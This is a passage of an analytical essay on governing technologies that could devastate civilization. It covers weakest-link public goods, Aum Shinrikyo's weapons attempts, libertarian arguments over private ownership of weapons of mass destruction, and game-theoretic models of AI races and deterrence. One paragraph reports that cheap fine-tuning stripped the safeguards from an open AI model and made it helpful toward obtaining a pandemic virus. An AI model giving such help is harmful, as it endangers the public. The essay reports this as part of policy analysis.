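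A vote centralizes the decision without police, as long as everyone respects the result. The biologists who paused their DNA experiments in the 1970s showed similar restraint. Such restraint does nothing to stop someone who wants to cause harm. A unanimity rule creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken member can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A world authority that needed every country's consent to act would have the same weakness.

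### The lowest stretch of the dyke

A public good is a benefit that people share whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists usually assume that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it is sometimes only as large as the smallest contribution. His example of such a "weakest-link" good was flood protection on a low-lying island where each resident builds part of a dyke. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest part and floods everyone.

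Containing a deadly virus can be a weakest-link good. If each of 200 countries had a 99% chance of keeping the virus inside its laboratories for a year, the chance of all 200 succeeding would be 13%.

Hirshleifer nevertheless found that people tend to provide weakest-link goods better than ordinary public goods, because anyone who neglects their part of the dyke also floods their own land. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* repeats an example in which two neighbours can each build a dyke at a cost of 1, and each gains 2 if both build. If one neighbour builds, the other gets 1 by building too and 0 by doing nothing, so neither has any reason to shirk once both have agreed to build. This is much more hopeful than an arms race, where each state does better by building weapons regardless of what the other does. But neither neighbour building is also an equilibrium,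 since one neighbour's dyke is useless without the other's.

Voluntary cooperation can therefore work if everyone wants to stay dry and trusts the others to do their part. It fails if one resident wants the island to flood or doesn't care. Supporters of a world police can reasonably argue that only force would close the gap that person leaves.

Brooks objects that a careful resident could build a dyke around their own land. Suppose two neighbours each own half of a square island. The careful one could protect their half by adding a wall down the middle, which would increase the total length of their wall from two sides of the square to three. This costs more, but the careless neighbour could no longer flood both properties. How much one unwilling person matters depends on whether other people can protect themselves. Vaccines might protect them against a virus, but they could hardly protect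 themselves against nuclear bombs that anyone could make in a kitchen.

### Is destruction getting easier?

Hanson, the economist who proposed fining AI developers for near misses, doubts that technology is moving in this direction. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post replying to Bostrom, Hanson wrote that many people in the technology industry believed small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but that nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend for any of these harms. The post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers who described the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are and found very fast growth up to the hydrogen bomb. But per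 dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heaviest weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that individuals have grown steadily more dangerous, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose hypothesis requires only one exceptional invention. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of explosives that ended in 1944. Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme scenarios, since people can imagine equally extreme ones in which stronger government goes wrong.

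AI may also be changing the trend. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen fears that AI could greatly increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence". Esvelt's result shows that safeguards on such models are cheap to remove, but turning a model's advice into a working weapon would still take work.

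### Aum Shinrikyo

The number of people who could cause a catastrophe matters less if almost none of them want to. Suppose one person in a million is willing, 180,000 people have the necessary skill, and skill and willingness are unrelated. The expected number of people with both is 0.18, so there would probably be nobody. If the technology became so easy to use that everyone had the skill, the expected number would be about 8,000.

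Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the clearest example of a group with the motive, plenty of money and some of the skill. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse, then decided to help bring one about after the cult failed badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme. It draws on a study by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues, who interviewed senior cult members, including some on death row.

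The cult spent millions of dollars on its weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level. Danzig's team estimated that the cult made 450 tonnes of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. Members sprayed large volumes from trucks near the parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases, but apparently nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid, nearly drowned and showed no sign of poisoning. The cult also sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but probably used only a harmless vaccine strain.

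The cult's chemical weapons did work. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). At the launch of his study, published by the think tank CNAS, Danzig explained that trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, CNAS, 2011). Nielsen counts the cult's biological programme among its successes, but the evidence from Danzig's interviews contradicts this.

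Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from the cult's failure that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons may be much harder than many have claimed. Bleek broadly agrees, since several other obstacles would have remained even if the cult had obtained a deadly strain. He counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons: Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

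But many of Aum's mistakes were particular to Aum. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the setbacks in its nuclear and chemical projects to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. A better-run group might avoid such mistakes. Aum also kept trying after every failure. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members probably helped without knowing what they were making. Members could not easily back out, because the cult had killed one who tried to leave and those in the inner circle had committed crimes together.

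Aum also shows that people willing to bring on an apocalypse can still worry about the police. The cult avoided ordering bacteria from official collections, apparently because investigators could have traced the purchase. After police arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not revive its biological programme until 1992. The prospect of punishment did not change the cult's aims, but the risk of interruption delayed its work and perhaps kept it from getting better materials. More alert policing might have stopped the cult. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul-smelling substance that had rained down around one of its buildings. Police collected samples but did not test them until after the sarin attack.

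### Holders who influence one another

Sotos assumes that holders act independently, which is often unrealistic because the same screening, training or political crisis can affect all of them at once. Suppose a million holders share a screening system that has a 90% chance of excluding everyone dangerous in a given year. If it fails, each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using the technology that year. On average p is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one use in a year is about 10%, compared with 63% if holders acted independently. There would be about ten uses, on average, in a year when the screening fails.

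If one use would destroy civilization, this clustering lowers the risk, because further uses in a bad year make no difference. Clustering could raise the risk from a technology like easy nukes, which would destroy civilization only after attacks on many cities. One attack may also inspire others. Bostrom expects that after the first attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, people everywhere would have the idea in mind. A first attack could also lead to stricter controls or better defences. The formula includes none of these effects.

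### Who would want to destroy civilization?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković complains that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Its membership changes, so a government that wants to reduce it needs to know what drives people into it. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

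A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, and Aum does not fit the theory well. The cult grew up in a democracy and attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose. Asahara's own predictions, the election defeat and the cult's earlier killings all seem to have contributed to its violence. One case cannot show how common these causes are, but this one makes it unlikely that totalitarianism is the whole explanation.

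Ćirković also warns that expanding surveillance and policing could radicalize more people, even if the government meant well. Suppose a police force stopped nine out of ten attacks but was so oppressive that it doubled the number of people who wanted to carry one out. The expected number of attacks would fall to a fifth of the original level, rather than a tenth. That would still be a large improvement, but a force that stopped only half of the attacks and caused the same resentment would not reduce the expected number at all.

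## Whether a private person may own a weapon of mass destruction

Police who stop people from building weapons use force against some who have hurt nobody and might never do so. This is especially hard for libertarians to justify, because their non-aggression principle permits force only against someone who has used or threatened it first. The principle allows people to own a rifle as long as they don't attack or threaten anyone with it, and the same reasoning seems to let a peaceful citizen own an atomic bomb. Libertarians disagree about whether it does.

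### Weapons that nobody can aim

Murray Rothbard, an American economist who wanted to abolish the state, gave the best-known libertarian argument against nuclear weapons. *War, Peace, and the State* (Rothbard, 1963) argues that if Smith robs Jones, Jones may use force to recover his property, but he may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch Smith, because that would be a crime against the innocent people in it. A person can aim a rifle at a criminal alone, but not a nuclear weapon. Rothbard concluded that using or threatening to use a nuclear weapon is a crime, except in the very rare case of a vast area inhabited only by criminals.

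Rothbard held governments to the same rule as everyone else, so in his view a state has no more right to nuclear weapons than a private person does. By the same reasoning, nuclear deterrence is wrong because it consists of threatening to kill civilians who have attacked nobody. He called nuclear disarmament the highest political good of his time and wanted all states to disarm "down to police levels".

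Rothbard named no authority that would make governments give up their nuclear weapons. He observed that no "super-State" stands above the existing ones, and he rejected collective security, in which many countries unite against an aggressor, because it turns local wars into worldwide ones. He relied instead on people to pressure their own governments. But that pressure would have to outweigh the incentive to keep up with armed rivals in every nuclear-armed country, including the dictatorships.

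### Reach and population density

In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Block and Block (2000) argue that owning a weapon can be aggression even if the owner never uses it or voices a threat. Their test is whether anybody could use the weapon purely in defence. A bazooka passes because its user can confine the damage to attackers. A hydrogen bomb in a city fails, so they conclude that anyone who keeps one there threatens the whole neighbourhood and that the law may forbid it.

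Whether a user can confine the damage depends on how many people live nearby. Block and Block therefore propose a lower limit on the power of privately owned weapons in more crowded places. They draw this limit as a curve along which power multiplied by population density stays constant, although they don't claim that anyone could measure this product. If power means the area that a weapon devastates, the product is the number of people living in that area. A bomb that devastates 100 square kilometres would reach 500,000 people in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, but only ten in a desert with one person per ten square kilometres.

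Block and Block would let each person keep an atom bomb if 1,000 people were spread evenly over Jupiter, where each would have about 60 million square kilometres, more than the area of Asia. In a world as crowded as a phone booth, they would ban pistols and perhaps knives. On Earth they would forbid nuclear weapons almost everywhere, since even in the Sahara or Antarctica the fallout would reach a few innocent people. They might allow a "clean" or very small bomb in such a place.

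They also consider people who want hydrogen bombs to destroy approaching meteors. Such an owner would need a rocket that costs billions of dollars, and they think this cost is enough to keep the bombs out of ordinary basements. Their argument relies on the price of rockets rather than on principle, and they concede that the problem could return if rockets became cheap.

Their test covers only weapons, so they would permit a nuclear power station or a laboratory that experiments with deadly viruses, even though an accident at either could harm people far away. A careless virologist might endanger many more people than the bomb collector the test would stop. The test would also be hard to apply to biology, because a virus grown for research may look the same as one grown to kill people.

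A collector might reply that the bomb is a work of art. Block and Block answer with an example in which an actor practising for a part rushes at a stranger with a rubber knife, shouting "Kill!" They say that a stranger who shoots him acts in self-defence, because the law should go by how things look to the person under threat. By the same reasoning, the views of the collector's neighbours count for more than the collector's own.

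### Property, possession and fear

In *Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2021) object that population density is irrelevant. A busy nightclub may be as crowded as a phone booth, but its owner decides whether guests may carry pistols, and people who dislike the rule can go elsewhere. They add that only acts can violate rights, and that possession is a relation between a person and a thing, not an act. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but it isn't an imminent attack on anybody, so the neighbours cannot claim self-defence.

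In their most effective objection, they imagine someone called Karen who feels threatened by a neighbour's semi-automatic rifle. If the law depends on whether people feel they are in danger, Karen can have the rifle banned, which few libertarians would accept.

Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, insisted that possessing a nuclear weapon itself violates rights. He compared it to a kidnapper who merely "possesses" a victim locked in the basement but is clearly committing a crime. He thought any reasonable person would see an atom bomb in the middle of a large city as a clear and present danger. He also argued that a rifle's owner can aim it at criminals alone, whereas the bomb would strike everyone for miles around.

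Fegley and Dominiak (2025), in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, answered that the act of kidnapping ends when the kidnapper locks the door, even though its effects continue. Otherwise, they argued, a kidnapper would be acting while asleep, or even after dying. They also said Block had assumed, without proving it, that the bomb was an imminent threat.

The kidnapping example doesn't help Block much, because the victim in the basement has already lost their freedom, while the bomb owner's neighbours have lost nothing yet. But he can answer Karen if he drops the appeal to feelings and relies only on what each weapon can do, since her fear doesn't make the rifle any harder to aim. The requirement that an attack be imminent also suits knives better than bombs, because a person who sees a knife has a few seconds to react, but a city may have no time between the owner's decision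 to detonate a bomb and the explosion.

Fegley and Dominiak also argue that it matters who was there first. Rothbard held that an airport built on empty land acquires the right to make a certain amount of noise, so people who later build houses beside it have no claim against it. By the same reasoning, someone who displayed a bomb on a remote planet could keep it after others chose to settle within the blast radius. This is a good argument against using population density alone, because the settlers would have accepted the danger. It helps a bomb owner on Earth much less, because the neighbours were nearly always there before the bomb. It doesn't help the maker of a pandemic virus, which would endanger people everywhere who were there before it.

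Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* uses the airport example to argue that property rights restrict private ownership of atomic bombs. It responds to the philosopher Christopher Freiman, who imagined a scientist building an atomic bomb in his garage and concluded that costs and benefits, rather than rights, should decide what weapons people may own. According to the article, the scientist imposes a risk on his neighbours' property, so he must either live far from everyone or buy permission from all the people an accident would affect, which would be prohibitively expensive in a city.

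### When people may forbid a risk

If a risk can violate someone's rights, libertarians need to decide how large the risk must be. The anarchist economist David Friedman doubts that a theory of rights can tell them. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1995), he imagines playing Russian roulette with the revolver pointed at someone else's head. Nearly everyone agrees that the other person may knock the gun away, but the answer is less clear if the gun has a million chambers instead of six. A private pilot has a tiny chance of crashing through any given roof within a thousand miles. If nobody may impose any risk without consent, the pilot must ask permission from everyone who lives there. If only significant risks count, somebody must decide which ones are significant, and Friedman sees no way to do that without weighing the consequences.

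Suppose a resident of a city of a million people owns a bomb that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of exploding by accident and killing everyone there. The risk to each resident is so small that most would ignore it if it came from an aeroplane. But the bomb causes an expected one death a year, and if 10,000 residents each owned one, the city would have about a 1% chance of being destroyed every year. A rule that considered only the risk from one owner to one neighbour could permit all of those bombs.

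Risk is central to Robert Nozick's reply to the anarchists in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asked why anyone should forbid a harmful act rather than allow it on condition that the culprit fully compensates the victims, leaving them no worse off than if the act had never happened. He answered partly that culprits may escape without paying, and partly that people dread some acts even when they expect compensation, and nobody compensates those who were frightened but unharmed. Both reasons apply to the bomb, which would also kill its victims, so they could not be compensated.

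Nozick could not forbid every risk, because that would make ordinary life impossible. He proposed that people may forbid an activity that is unusually dangerous when a particular person does it, but must sometimes compensate that person for the disadvantage. For example, they may stop someone with epilepsy from driving. That person might never have had an accident, and almost everyone else is free to drive, so those made safer by the ban should pay for costs such as taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on other people, because this is not a normal part of life that anyone needs. Owning an atomic bomb is much closer to roulette than to driving, so under Nozick's principle other people could probably ban it without compensating the owner.

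### From a protection agency to a state

Nozick used the same principle to argue that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagined a society in which people hire private agencies to protect them. One agency becomes dominant in each area, because clients prefer the one that wins its disputes. A few people hire no agency and punish wrongdoers themselves, and may punish the wrong person or punish too harshly. The agency's clients may forbid methods of justice that they consider too risky, and the agency enforces the ban for them. Anyone has the same right, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to use it, so it gains a near-monopoly on force. At this stage, which Nozick called the "ultraminimal state", it protects only those who pay.

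In Nozick's argument, the independents, who are not clients of the protection agency, can no longer enforce their own rights against its clients, so the agency owes them compensation. The cheapest way to compensate them is usually to protect them too. Once the agency protects everyone in its territory, it is a minimal state, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* defines as one restricted to protecting the rights of life, liberty, property and contract.

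Anarchists were not convinced. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) describes a 1969 open letter from Roy Childs to the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended a minimal state. Childs argued that if such a state shuts down a rival protection service, it initiates force, and if it leaves the rival alone, it isn't a state. Warren thinks Nozick's attempt to escape this dilemma fails at every step, partly because Nozick treated natural rights as restricted rather than absolute.

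If Nozick's argument works, it may justify a world agency with power over the most dangerous technologies, which is more than he intended. *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* objects that he took the boundaries of the agency's territory for granted, although clients and non-clients can come into conflict over any distance. If people may stop a reckless neighbour from endangering them, presumably they may also stop a laboratory on another continent whose viruses could reach them just as surely.

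But Nozick's agency has a monopoly because it is already the strongest in its area, and no such agency exists for the whole world. The nuclear-armed states could resist any that tried to form. A world agency would also owe much more compensation than neighbours would owe a private collector. A weak country that gives up nuclear weapons may lose its best means of deterring a stronger one. This is a serious disadvantage, so by Nozick's reasoning, an agency that disarmed the country would have to protect it from attack.

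### Defence as the hard case

A stateless society would face the same problem if it gave up nuclear weapons while hostile states kept theirs. Rothbard conceded in his later book *For a New Liberty* that the United States would probably crush a single American town that became a free society. David Friedman calls national defence "the hard problem" for anarchists. An invader could demand tribute from each town in turn and destroy one with a nuclear weapon to show that the threat was serious.

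Defence against long-range missiles has to cover a whole country. An interceptor that meets a missile a thousand miles from its target cannot protect only the people who have paid, so everyone has a reason to let others pay. A few farmers who want a dam could solve this problem by signing a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign, but among 200 million people, one secret supporter of the enemy could block the deal by refusing. An entrepreneur could instead buy most of the land, defend it and resell it at a higher price, but Friedman estimated around 1970 that the estate agents' commissions alone would be about $100 billion. He put the cost of a minimal national defence at $20 billion to $40 billion a year.

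He had some hope for charity and social pressure, and noted that Americans gave about $2 billion a year in tips. He thought local associations might also form to buy tax exemptions from the government and later take over defence. If none of this worked, he would keep a tax-funded defence as the "last vestige of government". He would still regard it as a gang of bandits, but it would keep worse gangs away.

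Other anarchists are more confident. Murphy (2017), in *Libertarian Law and Military Defense*, expects insurance companies to pay for defence because they would otherwise have to pay for the damage. Friedman had objected that an insurer that paid for defence would lose customers to cheaper rivals, whose customers would be protected anyway. Murphy admits that insurers might leave the cost to one another, but thinks that even ten of them offering $50 each for every enemy casualty would be enough to repel real invasions. This $500 bounty may discourage an army, but it would not stop a missile.

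Murphy was replying to Joseph Newhard, who wanted private defence agencies to have long-range nuclear weapons and threaten enemy cities with them. According to Farrell's *Dad's Nuke* (2004), the novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar case in a short story. Murphy objects that such attacks would kill infants and visitors who had done nothing wrong, and that the agencies might turn their weapons on their own customers. He adds that most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a society can evidently survive without them. But some of these countries depend on an allied state that has them.

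### Who may enforce the ban

A libertarian who accepts Rothbard's argument, or the one about imposing risks on neighbours, can regard a ban on private nuclear weapons as just without concluding that a government should enforce it. Under the non-aggression principle, people in danger may defend themselves or hire anyone they like to do it, so several competing agencies could have the right to disarm the same bomb owner. The private certifiers whom libertarians prefer to regulators could refuse the owner a certificate, but the owner would still have the bomb. An agency that broke in and found no bomb would have committed aggression. Fegley and Dominiak would object even if it found one, unless the owner had agreed not to keep it or was about to attack.

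Rothbard's principles would also apply to the enforcer. It could not fund itself through taxes, which he considered a form of aggression, and it could not have weapons that are illegitimate for everyone else. Harold Stassen's 1945 plan to give the United Nations 25 atomic bombs would have broken the rule on weapons.

Nozick's theory leaves more room for a central enforcer, if it compensates the people it disadvantages. David Friedman's approach may leave the most. He says he would steal a hundred-dollar piece of equipment if that were the only way to stop an asteroid from killing everyone. Someone who reasons this way could accept even a tax-funded world police if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe, but would first have to weigh that danger against the risk of tyranny.

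## Races and deterrence between rivals

A world police may be unnecessary for a technology that only a few governments or companies can build. They are easy to find and have a lot to lose, and each can threaten to respond if another goes too far. But rivals can push one another into risks that all of them would rather avoid. Bostrom counts this dynamic among the ways a technology could devastate civilization.

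### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

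In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth se. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at total safety, if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

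The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of each team's capability. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to reduce its safety until the runner-up would no longer gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. The winner's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. A team that leads by 0.1 when enmity is 0.5 is only 20% safe.

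A higher μ, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners, always reduces the risk. It can even mean that adding teams makes the race safer. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

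### Where regulation helps and where it is needless

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a race needs outside rules. In their model, developers who skip precautions move s times as fast as careful ones, but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

Suppose a very large prize is close. If everyone skips precautions, they reach it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But a reckless developer also beats every careful one to the prize, so imitation favours safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

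| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What developers end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Needless |

With more developers, the middle zone grows until the bottom zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include someone reckless. When the prize is far away, careful developers usually win anyway, and some extra risk-taking can be worth encouraging.

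The top row gives a good reason not to regulate every race, but it includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If each setback also harmed outsiders ten times as much as it harmed the developer, the total loss would be eleven times as large and the 33% boundary would fall to 3%. The boundary would be even lower for a technology that could kill millions of people.

Rivals might also enforce safety themselves. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful developers can slow a reckless rival by slowing themselves equally. If they are willing to halt both sides and the prize is large enough, safety prevails throughout the middle zone. Careful developers can also reward one another, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In several scenarios, these rewards promote safety without the danger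 of punishing useful innovation.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a similar game in which more than 300 participants raced in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and earned the player more, but increased the chance of a setback at the end. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, or when they were falling behind. The last two findings come from unplanned analyses, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that bigger penalties may do less to discourage unsafe moves than reassurance about what the rival is doing.

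### Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander made the general case against competition in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He argues that when people compete for one thing, such as profit or military power, someone will eventually get ahead by sacrificing something else that everyone values. The others must then do the same or fall behind. Once they all have, nobody is ahead, and everyone has lost what they sacrificed.

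In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all of them wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm installs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution. Others do the same, until the lake is as dirty as before.

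Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers or workers have so far kept such contests from destroying everything people value, but that technology is weakening these restraints. Coordination can also restrain competition, but any group that coordinates may face competitors outside it. He therefore hopes for a single power above all competition, in the form of a superintelligent AI that shares human values. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making authority at the highest level.

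The trap depends heavily on the number of competitors. If two farms produced the same total pollution, each one's waste would cost each of them $500 a month. An owner who switched off the filter would save $300 and lose $500, so both would leave their filters on without any rule. Three farms would also keep their filters on, but with four, an owner would lose only $250 and the trap would return. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) makes the same general point about models in which each actor bears only its share of the harm. But it still rates transformative AI as harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons, on an admittedly heuristic index.

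### When rivals choose to slow down

Two companies that would both be ruined by a disaster may behave more like the owners of the two-farm lake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

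For example, suppose each firm's profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety. A 5% yearly risk of disaster would cancel the extra growth, and at any higher risk both firms would be better off pacing. Whether they pace also depends on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low enough. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

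This is more encouraging for the firms than for everyone else. If the risk of a disaster were a constant 4% a year, both firms in the example would earn more by racing, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about a third. Like the firm that cannot pay for all the damage it does, they count only their own lost profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the risk that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. A pact between firms could end the contest without making them care about risks to the public.

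Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made the race safer, but the teams in their model decide only once, so knowledge can't help them respond to a rival who pulls ahead. AI companies decide repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them. That result is also a reason for outside evaluators to report on models that companies use only internally.

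### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest example of rivals restraining one another without a higher authority. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads and were hostile for four decades, but neither used a nuclear weapon against the other. Deterrence restrained the use of nuclear weapons but did not stop either country from building them.

Deterrence works best when each side has a secure second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still retaliate. Suppose two states keep their missiles in a few known places. Either could destroy most of the other's missiles by striking first, and would then suffer only 10 units of damage in retaliation, compared with 100 if it were struck first. A state that puts the chance of an attack above 10% would do better to strike. Its rival knows this, and so has more reason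 to expect an attack and to strike first itself. If both states hide their missiles on submarines, a state that strikes first also suffers 100 units of damage, so neither gains by striking first, however much it fears an attack.

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that the same logic would restrain new nuclear states. Governments often start conventional wars because they misjudge their chances of winning. With nuclear weapons, they don't need to estimate those chances precisely, because even a small chance of losing a few cities outweighs almost anything they could win. A poor country can deter an enemy with only a few warheads if the enemy can't be sure of destroying them. Waltz expected even brutal rulers to be careful, since they want to stay in power. He favoured a gradual spread over a rapid one or none.

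Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that the organizations that control nuclear weapons do not behave like Waltz's calculating states. For deterrence to hold, a rival must not attack while a new arsenal is still small, both sides must build forces that can survive an attack, and neither may use its weapons by accident or without authority. Sagan argued that military routines and interests threaten all three conditions. In the early 1950s, for example, the US Air Force planned to rely on overseas bomber bases that a Soviet attack could have destroyed, until civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed out the danger.

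Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) also collected near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. The alarm spread to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin a wiring fault triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 1979 a training program in an American warning computer made it look as if a huge Soviet attack had begun, and fighters took off before officers established that the warning was false.

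Waltz could answer that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, and that small arsenals are easier to control than the superpowers' were. But the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is very low. If the risk had been 1% a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, there would have been about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. India and Pakistan have provided evidence for both sides. A year after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and the fighting killed more than a thousand people by most counts. The conflict stayed limited, as Waltz would expect. But Sagan could point out that Pakistani officers had planned the operation partly because they thought nuclear weapons would protect them from a large Indian response.

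Waltz better explains why governments do not deliberately start nuclear wars, while Sagan better explains how one might start anyway. Sagan's objection matters more as the number of nuclear states grows, because each new one adds another organization that can make mistakes. Neither argument gives much reason to think that attackers would be deterred if they have no territory to lose or cannot be identified.

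### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligent AI that could give the rival lasting dominance. The threatened power could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs or, if that failed, physically damage its data centres. Each side knows this, which should deter both from trying to get far ahead.

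MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but sabotage must come before the rival's AI is finished, so MAIM relies on the kind of preventive strike that Sagan feared. MAIM also requires each side to remain vulnerable to sabotage, so securing data centres would undermine it, whereas securing nuclear weapons makes nuclear deterrence more stable.

States must also know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal acknowledges. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the researchers inside have discovered a much better algorithm. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, considers what changes the proposal would need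 to work as deterrence. Any such scheme requires a level of progress that outsiders can detect in time to stop it.

These doubts weaken the threat. In the weapons race described at the start, a state that built while its rival refrained gained 1 point, so an expected loss of more than 1 would deter it. Suppose the state would lose 3 points if its project were sabotaged, but the rival has a 60% chance of noticing the project in time and then a 50% chance of stopping it. The expected loss is only 0.9, so the state builds. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

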